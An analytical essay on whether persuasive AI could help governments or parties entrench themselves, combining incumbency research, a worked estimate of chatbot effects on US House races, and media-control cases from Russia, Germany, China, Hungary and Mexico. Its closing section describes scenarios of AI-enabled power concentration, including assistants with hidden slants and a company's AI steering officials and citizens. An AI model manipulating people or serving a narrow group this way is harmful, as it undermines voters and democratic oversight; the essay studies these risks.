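Presidents can sometimes cancel elections, which mayors usually can't do. For national governments, Descamps and colleagues therefore measured whether a party was still in power after its term should have ended, with or without winning another election. They used presidential and parliamentary elections held since 1945. For Barack Obama's victory in November 2008, for example, they checked who was president in May 2013, four years and 180 days later.

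Six months after the scheduled end of the term, about 47% of narrow winners held power, compared with about 37% of narrow losers, a gap of 10 percentage points. If office had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 or 7 times in 100, so the evidence for an average advantage is weak. Three years after the scheduled end, winners were no more likely than losers to be in power.

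The average conceals large differences between regions.

| Elections in | Effect of a narrow win on holding power six months past the term |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | +26 points |
| Africa | +42 points |
| Latin America | −10 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Asia and Oceania | −17 points |

Across OECD countries, the advantage was 19 points and lasted up to three and a half years past the scheduled end of the term. The advantage therefore doesn't necessarily fade everywhere, even though the worldwide average does.

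### Fair wins, unfair wins and missing elections

A party can be in power after its term because it won a fair election, because it won an unfair one, or because no election took place. Descamps and colleagues estimated the effect of a narrow win on each of these outcomes. The three effects add up to the total effect on whether the party is in power after its term.

As an invented example, suppose 48% of narrow winners and 28% of narrow losers in a group of autocracies hold power six months after the term ends.

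| How the party came to hold power | Narrow winners | Narrow losers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a fair election | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Won an unfair election | 18% | 6% | +12 |
| No election took place | 10% | 2% | +8 |
| Total | 48% | 28% | +20 |

Winning office would then raise the chance of staying in power by 20 points without making anyone more popular.

The real results are similar. In OECD countries, nearly all of the advantage came from winning fair elections. In autocracies, the total advantage was also 20 points, almost entirely because fair elections did not follow. When the next election did take place there, having won the previous one lowered a party's chance of winning by 14 points. In the least democratic fifth of countries, 17% of elections were followed by a late election or none at all, compared with 2% in the most democratic fifth.

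The figures for autocracies may overstate the effect of winning, because chance may not have decided close elections there. Narrow winners were more likely than narrow losers to have already been in power, which suggests that some governments rigged close counts. Descamps and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for governments that had first won a fair election. In African and low-income countries, part of these governments' advantage still came from making the next election unfair, delaying it or canceling it.

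This last result suggests the most plausible way for persuasion to cause lock-in. A party could use AI to win one fair election and then use the power of the state to avoid another. Persuasion would need to work only once, so the party could succeed even if the effect faded within months or rivals caught up a year later. The outcome would depend on whether courts, election officials and the party's own members could stop the government from changing the rules.

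Governments in the least democratic countries are less likely to depend on persuasion to stay in power, because they already have cruder methods. Persuasion could still make those methods easier to use. A ruler who convinced most people that a war or an economic crisis justified delaying an election would face fewer protests than one who simply canceled it.

Countries between these extremes may have the most to lose from persuasive AI. Narrow winners there are the least likely to stay in power past their term, because voters often remove governments and institutions are strong enough to make them leave. Better persuasion could make voters less likely to remove a government. But if AI only cancelled a 17-point handicap, like the one narrow winners face in Asia and Oceania, a narrow winner would be as likely to hold power later as a narrow loser. Governments would change less often, but incumbents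 would still be far from locked in.

Descamps and colleagues found that incumbents' advantage in national elections had generally fallen worldwide in recent decades, including between 2005 and 2023, even as the share of unfair elections rose. In autocracies and after unfair elections, however, the advantage was larger after 1990 than before. The data end in 2023, too early to show any effect of today's persuasive AI.

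### Incumbents who never face a close race

All these estimates describe incumbents who nearly lost, so they may not apply to those who won by more. Hainmueller, Hall and Snyder (2014) illustrate this problem in *Assessing the External Validity of Election RD Estimates* with a 2-point window that includes only about 8% of races for American statewide offices since 1946. They asked 165 researchers, mostly political scientists, whether the advantage would be larger or smaller than in such close races if the winner had received 50–60% of the vote. About a third expected it to be larger, a third smaller and a third the same.

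The advantage of holding office could plausibly be larger in close districts or in safer ones. Legislators in close districts have more reason to work hard for votes, but the same gain from office can deter more challengers in a safer district. If holding office adds 5 points to the incumbent's expected vote, a challenger in an evenly divided district can still expect 45%, and a strong candidate may think that worth a try. Where the challenger's party would otherwise expect 45%, the same 5 points leave it with 40%, and strong candidates may stay away. An AI advantage of a few points could have a similar effect in districts where the incumbent's party is already ahead.

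Hainmueller and colleagues tried to find out whether the incumbency advantage in statewide offices extends beyond close races. They looked for information about each race that predicted the next result so well that adding the previous margin didn't improve the prediction. They could then compare winners and losers of less close races who were alike in these respects. The advantage was about the same for winners with up to 57.5% of the vote as for those who had barely won. The method can't be used to estimate the advantage for a governor who wins with 70%, or for a ruling party whose opponents have given up.

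*Much Ado About Nothing* (Erikson and Rader, 2017) defends the use of close House races against Caughey and Sekhon's criticism. Even if that defense is right, a comparison of close races would never include a fully entrenched incumbent. For example, 20 members of a 100-seat legislature might face close races. If AI made ten of them unbeatable, later estimates would be based on the other ten. The measured advantage could stay the same, or even fall, although voters could realistically remove only half as many legislators as before.

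Researchers looking for AI-driven entrenchment would therefore also need to track how many races are close and how many strong challengers run. A drop in either would not prove entrenchment by itself, because districts can also become safe when voters of one party move into them. A clearer sign would be incumbents who kept winning by wide margins after scandals or recessions like those that unseated similar politicians in the past.

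## A worked estimate of the electoral advantage

In November 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, lost his seat to the Democrat Sean McCann by 6,504 votes out of 367,662, according to the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*. That is a margin of 1.8 points. A persuasive chatbot that only Huizenga had might have saved him, depending on how many voters talked to it, how many of them changed their vote, and how much of the change lasted until they voted:

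shift in vote share = (reach × change in vote choice per conversation × share of that change surviving to election day) − the same product for the rival.

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published forecast. Some of its inputs come from experiments and real campaigns, and the rest are assumptions. When one percentage point of the vote shifts from one candidate to the other, the margin between them changes by two points.

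### A low case and a high case

In the low case, 1.9% of voters have the conversation. A campaign might reach that share if it texted everyone and 1% replied, and another 0.9% responded to an online advertisement, which is the response rate Chen and colleagues got when they offered people on Meta $1 to chat. In the high case, half the electorate has the conversation. No campaign has come close to that, and only a search engine or a very popular assistant has a large enough audience.

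Both cases assume that the conversation takes place just before the vote, the rival has no AI, and the candidate's share rises by 5 points among people who talk to the chatbot. This 5-point rise is close to the 4.5 points implied by Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, but almost four times the 1.3 points implied by their American one.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.9% | 50% |
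| Shift in vote share | 0.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Shift in margin | 0.2 points | 5 points |
| Change in Huizenga's margin | about 700 votes | about 18,400 votes |

Huizenga would still have lost by about 5,800 votes in the low case. In the high case he would have won by almost 12,000.

Even the low case may be too high. Chen and colleagues projected that showing their Meta offer to 130 million adults would yield 57,000 votes, a shift of 0.04 percentage points, which is less than half the shift in the low case.

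### From a lead to a chance of winning

A lead matters more in a predictable race than in an unpredictable one. Suppose that the two candidates would otherwise be level, and that the final margin varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of results fall within 5 points of what one would expect. If the results follow a bell curve, then

chance of winning = Φ(lead / 5),

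where Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations above its center.

| Version of the estimate | Lead (points) | Chance of winning once | Chance of five straight wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| Low case | 0.2 | 52% | 4% |
| High case | 5.0 | 84% | 42% |
| High case, rival makes half the effort | 2.5 | 69% | 16% |
| High case, conversations a month before the vote | 2.0 | 66% | 12% |
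| High case, a month before and rival makes half the effort | 1.0 | 58% | 7% |
| High case, conversations five to ten months before | 0.7 | 56% | 5% |
| High case, American effect of 1.3 points | 1.3 | 60% | 8% |

The rows for earlier conversations assume that 40% of the effect remains after a month and 14% after five to ten months, as in the experiments on policy opinions. If Huizenga's campaign had reached half the district a month before the vote, the chatbot would have been worth about 7,400 votes, just enough for him to keep the seat. If McCann had made half the effort at the same time, Huizenga would have lost by about 2,800 votes.

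In the low case, the advantage is so small that decay and a rival's reply make little practical difference. The estimate depends mainly on the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation. If 10% did, matching the highest response rate that one seller of AI texting gave NPR, the lead would be 1 point rather than 0.2.

A candidate needs a lead of about 11.6 points to have a 99% chance of winning. An effect of 5 points can't produce a lead that large, because even if every voter in the district talked to the chatbot, the lead would be only 10 points. One-sided persuasion on this scale can make a candidate the clear favorite in an even race, but it can't make that candidate practically unbeatable on its own.

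The assumed standard deviation of 5 points is reasonable for a race that looks level just before the vote. In 2026 the final polling averages put the Democrats 8.6 points ahead in the national House vote, and they won it by more than 14, an error of more than 5 points. But a standard deviation of 5 points is too small for predicting several elections ahead, because the national margin had moved by almost 17 points since 2024. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a party with a 5-point lead would win 69% of the time instead of 84%, and its chance of winning five straight elections would fall from 42% to 16%.

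### How many House seats each case could flip

Most districts are not evenly split, so the number of seats at stake depends on how many races are close. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* counts six House races in 2024 with a margin below 1 point, 32 between 1 and 5 points, and 30 between 5 and 10. Unofficial counts for 2026 put those figures at 13, 55 and 58.

If one party alone had persuasive AI in every district, it could gain only the seats it would otherwise have narrowly lost. In an incomplete count published by Good Morning America after the 2024 election, Republicans led by 3 points or less in 12 districts and by 6 or less in 17, so a 5-point shift in the margin toward Democrats would have given them between 12 and 17 more seats. Democrats won the other 2024 races within 5 points.

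| Party with the only AI | Seats gained in 2024 | Seats gained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, low case | none | none |
| Republicans, low case | 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Democrats, high case | 12–17 | about 43 |
| Republicans, high case | 21–26 | about 25 |

The low case would not have changed control of the House in either year. But all four seats it would have given Republicans in 2026 were held by Republican incumbents who lost. One was Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, whose defeat took the Democrats to 258 seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). Another was Brad Finstad of Minnesota, who trailed by 324 votes and asked for a recount (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). A very small advantage can therefore keep individual incumbents in office. In smaller contests, a handful of voters can decide the result. Skinner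 reports that a Republican incumbent in the Texas legislature won by seven votes, so the result would have been reversed if four of those voters had switched.

The high case would have been enough to change control of the House in 2024 but not in 2026. In 2024 Republicans held the House by a combined 7,309 votes in their three closest wins, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Democrats needed three more seats for a majority, and a lead of little more than 1 point would have won them those districts. In 2026 a 5-point lead would have saved 17 Republican incumbents, about half of those who lost to Democrats, but Democrats would still have had around 235 seats, with 218 needed for control. Republicans would have needed a lead of roughly 10 points everywhere to keep the House.

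The 2024 result also shows why reach limits a campaign more than money does. Democrats would have needed about 3,660 Republican voters in the right three districts to switch. At five switches per 100 conversations, that would have taken about 73,000 conversations. At $3 each, they would have cost about $220,000, less than 1% of the $27 million that outside groups spent on the Colorado seat alone. But Democrats would have had to hold conversations with about 6% of everyone who voted in the three districts, several times the share of people who have replied to campaigns' texts.

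A party would also have to know where to use its advantage. In May 2026 the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan election newsletter, rated only 16 seats as toss-ups and another 16 as leaning toward one party, according to Bloomberg Government's *Control of US House Hinges on Historically Low Number of Seats* (2026). In the end 126 races finished within 10 points. A party that had used its AI only in those 32 seats would have missed most of the close races. It could have run the software everywhere at little cost, but winning voters' attention everywhere would have been expensive.

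### Why persistence can matter more than size

So far each election has started afresh, which leaves out the feedback loop on which the entrenchment argument depends. Let w be the number of points that each win adds to the lead, and d the fraction of the existing lead that survives from one election to the next. After a win,

next lead = d × current lead + w.

If the incumbent keeps winning, the lead stops growing when what it loses between elections equals what a win adds, which happens at

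w / (1 − d).

The fraction d covers two years for a House seat and includes anything that carries an advantage over to the next election, such as data, an audience, or rules on who may use AI. It differs from the share of a persuasive effect that survives until election day, which concerns voters' opinions over a few weeks or months.

With w = 2 and d = 0.2, the lead levels off at 2.5 points, which wins an even race 69% of the time. Raising d to 0.85 brings the long-run lead to 13.3 points, which wins 99.6% of the time. Doubling w instead, with d still at 0.2, would bring it only to 5 points. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.85, the lead eventually reaches 3.3 points, more than the 2.5 points from an advantage that starts four times as large but mostly disappears between elections.

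But a persistent lead takes a long time to build. With w = 2 and d = 0.85, an incumbent needs 13 straight wins, or 26 years in the House, to reach the 11.6-point lead that gives a 99% chance of winning. The lead is small in the early elections, so the incumbent can easily lose them. After a first victory, the chance of winning all of the next five elections is about 36%, compared with 15% if d is 0.2.

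The value of d also affects what happens after a defeat. Suppose a loss hands the 2 points to the rival. With a d of 0.2, an incumbent who loses despite the long-run lead of 2.5 points starts the next race 1.5 points behind, a marginal shift that makes the new office-holder the favorite. With a d of 0.85, an incumbent who loses despite the long-run lead of 13.3 points still starts the next race 9.3 points ahead and has a 97% chance of returning to office. This is close to lock-in, since voters can remove the incumbent only by producing an extraordinary result twice.

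### Evidence on how much carries over

Nobody has measured d for persuasive AI, which would require following campaigns through at least two elections. Indirect evidence suggests d is low for an ordinary campaign. If changed opinions were all that carried over from one House election to the next, d would be at most about 14%, the share of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after five to ten months. A lead that gained 2 points per win would then level off at 2.3 points.

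A lead in technology also fades within months, and incumbents' financial advantage doesn't seem to grow with each term. Records of which conversations changed people's minds could give a longer-lasting advantage, but they have improved the best models only a little.

Repeated use is the main reason to think that persuasion itself might persist. Chen and colleagues tested only a single conversation, but expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached. They add that sustaining long-term use would be expensive, though a company whose assistant people already use every day would not bear that cost.

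A d as high as 0.85 is more likely to come from control over who can reach voters, because a government's hold on a broadcaster or an undiscovered slant in a widely used assistant may not weaken between elections. Such an advantage could become dangerous even if it is small in any one election.

### What the estimate rests on

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, low case | 1.9% | Measured response rates of about 1% per channel; the assumption is that every voter sees both the text and the advertisement, and that different people respond to each |
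| Reach, high case | 50% | Assumed |
| Change in vote choice | 5 points | Assumed, near the top of the range from paid experiments |
| Survival to election day | 100%, 40% or 14% | The lower two measured for policy opinions and assumed for votes |
| Rival's effort | None or half | Assumed |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 5 points | Assumed |
| Close seats in 2024 and 2026 | See above | Measured, with some counts unofficial |
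| Gain from each win, w | 2 points | Assumed |
| Carry-over between elections, d | 0.2 or 0.85 | Assumed |

The most important input without good evidence is the effect on people who choose to reply. A campaign's supporters may be the most willing to talk, and their views can't shift much further in its favor. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who began fairly supportive (at the 75th). If mostly supporters reply, 5 points is too high an estimate of the effect. A campaign can counter this by choosing whom to contact, as Defend Our Courts did when it targeted undecided voters in Wisconsin.

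The formula also counts each AI conversation as if it replaced no other campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net effect of AI persuasion depends on what it displaces. If a voter would otherwise have talked to a canvasser who was half as persuasive, the AI's net contribution is half its measured effect. The estimate is therefore too high for well-staffed campaigns, but not for those that could never have afforded canvassers.

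Leaving out turnout lowers the estimate. If half the electorate had the conversation and half of them were already supporters, the rise of 2 to 3 points in American supporters' stated likelihood of voting could add about 0.6 points to the high case's 5-point margin. This assumes people would do as they said, which many don't.

More seriously, the estimate takes both candidates as given, so it omits challengers who never run. An incumbent with a reputation for unbeatable AI might face only weak opponents. Even a weak challenger can come close. In New Jersey's 9th district in 2024, according to Inside Elections, the Democrat Nellie Pou won by 5 points against a perennial candidate who had raised only $40,000. A stronger opponent might have won. If AI kept such opponents from running, an incumbent's advantage would be larger than the number of votes the AI changed. The omission would instead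 make the estimate too high if cheap AI made a $40,000 campaign competitive.

The odds above also treat each race as independent, although districts tend to move together. Just before the 2026 election, Inside Elections projected that Democrats would gain 20 to 30 seats (Stevenson, 2026, *10 House Races That Will Decide the Midterms*). Democrats gained about 45, because many districts moved further toward them than forecasters had expected.

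Suppose that AI gives a party a 5-point lead in 40 otherwise even seats that decide control of a legislature. If the results were independent, the party would win about 34 of them on average and would almost never win fewer than half. Its majority would look secure, although each member could still lose. If a national swing moved all 40 seats together, the party would win them all 84% of the time and lose them all 16% of the time. Treating races as independent therefore exaggerates how safe a majority is. When seats swing together, voters can remove a whole party at once, unless the party can use AI to persuade them not to blame it for whatever caused the swing.

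## What happens when one side controls the media

In most of the elections covered so far, both sides could reach voters, even if one had far more money. A party that controls broadcasting can address voters every day for years while its rivals barely appear. It can repeat a message before the effect fades, and no rival campaign cancels that effect. Studies of contested campaigns may therefore understate what one-sided persuasion can do. Economists have measured the effect of one-sided persuasion in a few places where some people had a second source of news and others didn't.

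### An independent channel in Russia

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studied Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. State television covered almost the whole country, but only three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, the only national channel independent of the government. Because NTV had inherited much of its transmitter network from a Soviet educational channel, the researchers could treat reception as largely a matter of chance after adjusting for observable differences between places.

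Where people could receive NTV, the government's party, Unity, won 8.9 percentage points less of the vote and the main opposition parties together won 6.3 points more. The gap between them moved by about 15 points, three times the lead in the worked estimate for a campaign whose AI talked to half the electorate. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, so NTV may have persuaded some of Unity's potential voters to stay at home. Based on these figures, if nobody had been able to watch NTV, Unity would have won nearly 7 points more than the 23% it received nationally.

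Unity was only about three months old, so voters had no settled opinion of it. Bartels expects messages to have their largest effects in that situation. State television would probably have helped a party less if Russians had known it for a decade.

The alternative didn't last. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV in 2001, so later governments faced much less criticism on national television.

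### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

In Germany, control of radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without good reception before and after this change. When the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic introduced political news that favored them, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the radio broadcast Nazi propaganda. By the election of March 5, the last in which other parties could compete, radio was increasing support for the Nazis.

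Five weeks of propaganda were therefore enough to reverse the effect. But the Nazis still won only 43.9% of the vote, even though they also controlled the police and had arrested many Communists. They used other means to make themselves impossible to remove. Later that month, with the Communist deputies excluded and stormtroopers in the building, parliament gave Hitler the power to pass laws without it. By July the government had banned every other party.

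The dictatorship held no free elections, so Adena and colleagues studied how radio affected other behavior. Radio helped the Nazis recruit party members while they were consolidating power. Later it led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and take part in anti-Semitic acts, but only where anti-Semitism had historically been strong. Where it had been weak, the propaganda reduced such behavior. Even a monopoly on broadcasting didn't persuade everyone, but by then the regime no longer needed the consent of those it hadn't persuaded.

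### Beijing students who ignored free access

If a government stays in power by blocking other sources of information, giving people access to them should weaken it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They randomly gave some of the students free software to bypass China's internet censorship and tracked them for 18 months. They also gave some of these students small incentives to visit blocked Western news sites over four months.

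Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked news sites. Price can't have been the main obstacle before the experiment either. Such software was free or cost up to $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought it.

The incentives had a much larger effect. Students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to it paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Students given both access and incentives also trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about the economy and were more likely to want political change. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and behavior, access plus incentives moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. These students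 were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan on protesting.

Students passed on little of what they learned. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulations, censorship remains effective even if many more students receive free access, because few use it and those who do tell too few others. If every student also received the encouragement, the whole student population would become informed. The simulations leave out any government response, and the government had little reason to respond to the experiment while it was small.

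David Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that demand for information matters as well as supply: "We need to tell people where to look." A ruling party can therefore benefit from controlling the main channels even when others stay open. Its opponents have to give people a reason to leave the sources they already use.

### How Fidesz gained control of Hungarian media

Hungary is a recent example of this softer kind of control. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. It passed new media laws and filled the media regulator with its own nominees. The government steered state advertising toward friendly outlets, and businesspeople close to Orbán bought others. The main opposition newspaper, *Népszabadság*, closed in 2016, a few weeks before a company linked to one of these businesspeople bought its publisher.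 In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

Independent outlets survived, including the popular television channel RTL, so this was never a monopoly. Observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, measured how television news divided its political airtime for the April 2026 election. The figures below come from their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026).

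| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza (main opposition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (owned by KESMA) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

Airtime understates the bias, because these channels mostly portrayed Tisza negatively and the government positively or neutrally. Two private channels, RTL and ATV, were broadly balanced.

The government also had ways of reaching voters that no challenger could buy. Orbán sent them letters on official letterhead about the war in Ukraine. Public bodies sent messages echoing the Fidesz campaign to people who had given their contact details when registering for government programs. A state-owned energy company put up billboards about "security", one of the party's main themes.

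Fidesz used generative AI mainly to make videos. One showed a little girl asking about her father and then showed his execution, apparently in Ukraine. Another, on Orbán's Facebook page, showed Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, taking a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The posts labeled both videos as AI-generated. Other AI videos by political actors warned that Tisza would raise taxes or bring back conscription. Experts cited by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) attributed at least 90% of the campaign's disinformation to domestic sources, primarily Fidesz.

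Campaigns could buy less reach on social media than before because Google and Meta had stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union. ODIHR cites fact-checkers who found that 14 Fidesz candidates still ran 181 Facebook advertisements in less than a month. Facebook classified only 19 of them as political and took those down. These were one-way messages, so the campaign was a test of captured media and AI-made videos, but not of chatbots that could answer a voter's objections.

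### Why Fidesz lost in 2026

Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Turnout was almost 80%, a record. Orbán left office after 16 years. *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026), a summary from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), describes the transfer of power as peaceful.

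Media bias can't explain the change in Fidesz's vote since 2022, when the party won 54.1% with much the same media support. The assembly's full report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), cites economic stagnation, very high inflation, falling living standards and worsening public services. Pro-government channels could blame Brussels or Ukraine for high prices, but they couldn't keep voters from noticing them. A scandal over a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case also damaged the party in 2024.

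The media may still have made the defeat smaller. Nobody has measured this, and the Russian results offer only a crude comparison. In 2022 Fidesz beat an alliance of opposition parties by 54.1% to 34.4%. If media bias shifted votes in Hungary as much as the absence of NTV did in Russia, fair coverage would have changed the result to about 45% to 41%. Fidesz would still have won, and the real effect was probably smaller because Hungarians had known Orbán for decades. One-sided media could have given Fidesz its two-thirds majorities even if the party would have governed without that advantage.

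The electoral rules gave the leading party a larger share of seats than of votes. Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54.1% of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 71% with 53.2% in 2026. The government had redrawn more than a third of the single-member districts in 2024, and many people who spoke to ODIHR thought the changes favored Fidesz. But the new districts didn't help Fidesz enough once it was almost 15 points behind. Rules that made it hard for small parties to compete may even have hurt the government, because several opposition parties stood aside for Tisza.

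The same amplification may have prevented a different kind of entrenchment, in which a party loses power but many of its laws and appointees remain. Fidesz had written many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, and had given allies long terms in supposedly independent bodies. The elected members of the National Election Commission, for example, serve until 2031. Under a purely proportional system, Tisza's 53.2% would have given it about 106 seats, enough to remove Orbán but far short of the 133 needed to change those laws.

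Patronage may also have kept some voters loyal, but no estimate separates its effect from that of television. During the campaign, the government publicized an extra monthly pension payment and higher student scholarships. ODIHR also received credible reports of vote buying and of pressure on poor voters who depended on public work programs or social services, including in Roma communities.

Tisza also found ways to reach voters without the media. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, reports that Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and that over 2,500 local groups campaigned for the party. D-Hub, which clearly sympathizes with Tisza, calls Orbán's AI campaign a flop. His defeat shows that the campaign's videos didn't win him enough support, though they may still have persuaded some voters.

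### Seventy-one years of one party in Mexico

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency under various names from 1929 to 2000, far longer than Orbán's 16 years. The political scientist Kenneth Greene explains in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) how a party can win for decades without relying mainly on fraud. The PRI ran a state that owned much of the economy, so it could divert public money to its campaigns, give government jobs to supporters and have public employees campaign for it.

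Greene argues that this advantage also changed who joined the opposition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a political career is worth 10 to an ambitious person and that the ruling party wins 90% of races. Joining the ruling party is then worth 9 on average and joining the opposition 1, so only someone who values opposing the government's policies at more than 8 will join the opposition. Such people tend to hold strong views and choose platforms that put off ordinary voters. The opposition then keeps losing, so moderates stay away. If the ruling party won only 60% of races, the threshold would fall to 2 and many moderates would join.

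As a result, Mexico's opposition parties sat to the left and right of the PRI and struggled to attract centrist voters or work together. The entrenchment argument depends on this kind of feedback loop, but here the loop works through careers and party membership and doesn't require anyone to change a voter's mind.

The loop weakened after a debt crisis in 1982. The government sold or closed most of its more than 1,100 state-owned companies, which left the PRI with less to hand out. Reforms in the 1990s gave other parties public funding and airtime, and made the electoral authority independent. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Economic failure alone can't explain the timing of these losses, because the party survived the crisis of the 1980s, though it may have needed fraud to win the 1988 presidential election, when the system for reporting results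 broke down during the count.

Fidesz only partly fits Greene's account, because it lost while it still had more money than its rivals. It received 68% of the public funding for parliamentary groups in 2024, and parliament abolished limits on campaign spending the following year. But its opponents avoided the trap Greene describes. They united behind Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who campaigned on everyday concerns and used patriotic symbols that appealed to conservative voters.

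### Which conditions AI would change

State television helped Unity, most plausibly because voters had nothing else to judge the party by. Persuasive AI could help a government exploit such ignorance further, because voters might first hear about a new challenger from an assistant the government influences. Magyar became famous in February 2024 through an interview on an independent YouTube channel. If most Hungarians had instead learned about him from an assistant that repeated the government's account, his party, Tisza, might have grown more slowly.

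AI could also reduce the backfire that Adena and colleagues found. A radio station broadcasts the same speech to everyone, including listeners it repels, whereas a chatbot can choose its arguments after hearing what someone believes. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger advantage for AI among a policy's opponents, but those participants had no reason to fear or distrust whoever ran the system. People who already dislike a government may not listen to its chatbot, even if it tailors its arguments to them.

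The Beijing results suggest that AI assistants could either weaken or strengthen the government's censorship. Students ignored uncensored news because they had to seek it out and didn't expect it to be worth the effort. Someone who uses an uncensored assistant for homework might come across the same facts without seeking them out. A censored assistant that is just as useful would prevent this, and its users might never notice what it left out. The outcome therefore depends largely on which assistant people adopt for reasons unrelated to politics. Open-weight models make it harder to block uncensored assistants completely, but few people will bother to run one if they see no need.

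Cheaper campaigning could weaken the loop Greene describes. If software can do some of the work of committed activists, a new party can rely less on people with extreme views and may attract moderates sooner. It would still struggle against a ruling party that controls people's jobs, because persuasive messages don't replace the salary a supporter could lose.

Persuasive AI has the least effect on coercion. The Nazis banned their rivals after failing to win a majority, and the PRI's advantage depended on jobs and money. Fidesz had biased media and public resources, but it let opponents campaign and accepted the count. Suppose its chatbot had talked to every voter just before the election and moved five in every hundred voters from Tisza to Fidesz. The gap would have narrowed by 10 points, and Fidesz would still have lost by more than 4. To stay in power, it would have needed an assistant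 that shaped opinion more deeply over several years, or a willingness to ignore the result.

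## Scenarios in which AI persuasion helps a small group keep power

Fidesz used AI to campaign, but writers on AI-enabled power concentration worry mostly about a future in which a few people control systems that can do most human work. Hadshar describes three dynamics that could then put a small group in charge. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize existing institutions, for example in a coup. In the second, economic forces make a company or country rich enough to bypass those institutions. The third is "epistemic interference", which weakens most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it. Persuasion belongs mainly to the third, which Hadshar thinks probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power by itself.

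In Hadshar's fictional example, the three work together. By 2032 AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between two of them, Apex and Paradox. A government council that runs on Apex's software produces economic models that predict collapse if the merger fails, and citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it. The president gives up. Apex can influence both the president and the public at once only because the government already depends on its systems.

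Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, put more weight on wealth and the news media. They argue that the flood of AI disinformation predicted for the 2024 elections did little, and that the serious risks will take years or decades to develop. They cite research in which inequality predicts democratic decline even in old democracies, though they suggest that billionaires may want to keep some features of democracy because a powerful autocrat would threaten their own independence. Meanwhile, AI summaries take readers and revenue from the news sites they draw on, so fewer reporters hold officials to account while a few technology companies gain control over what people read. In this account, persuasion gets easier even without a highly persuasive chatbot, because fewer people are left to contradict it.

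In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, 2026), Stefan Torges estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is useful mainly for comparing routes to such control. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government.

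The four scenarios below include judgments about how much each step depends on persuasion. Persuasion is necessary if the step would fail without it, helpful if it makes the step easier, and incidental if the step would go much the same way without it.

### A government that entrenches itself through elections

| Step | Role of persuasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A party wins a free election | Helpful | Chatbots changed stated votes in paid experiments, but nobody has shown this in a real campaign |
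| It fills courts, regulators and public media with allies | Incidental | Fidesz needed only its majority in parliament |
| It starves rivals of money and audiences | Incidental | Mexico's PRI and Fidesz relied on public resources |
| It wins again after governing badly | Necessary if the election is still free | Fidesz failed to do this in 2026 |

The last step is the hardest, because candidates in the worked estimate could still lose even with a large one-sided advantage. A party that succeeded at the second and third steps might avoid the last one by making the next election unfair. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, an older profile that draws largely on the report *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calls this route "autocratisation". In its example, a leader might use AI to subdue the opposition through surveillance and law enforcement, which works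 even on people who can't be persuaded.

Hadshar described a quieter version in an interview that Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. In it, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favor the companies behind them. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever promises the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. It hardly matters who persuades the voters, because the companies find every candidate acceptable.

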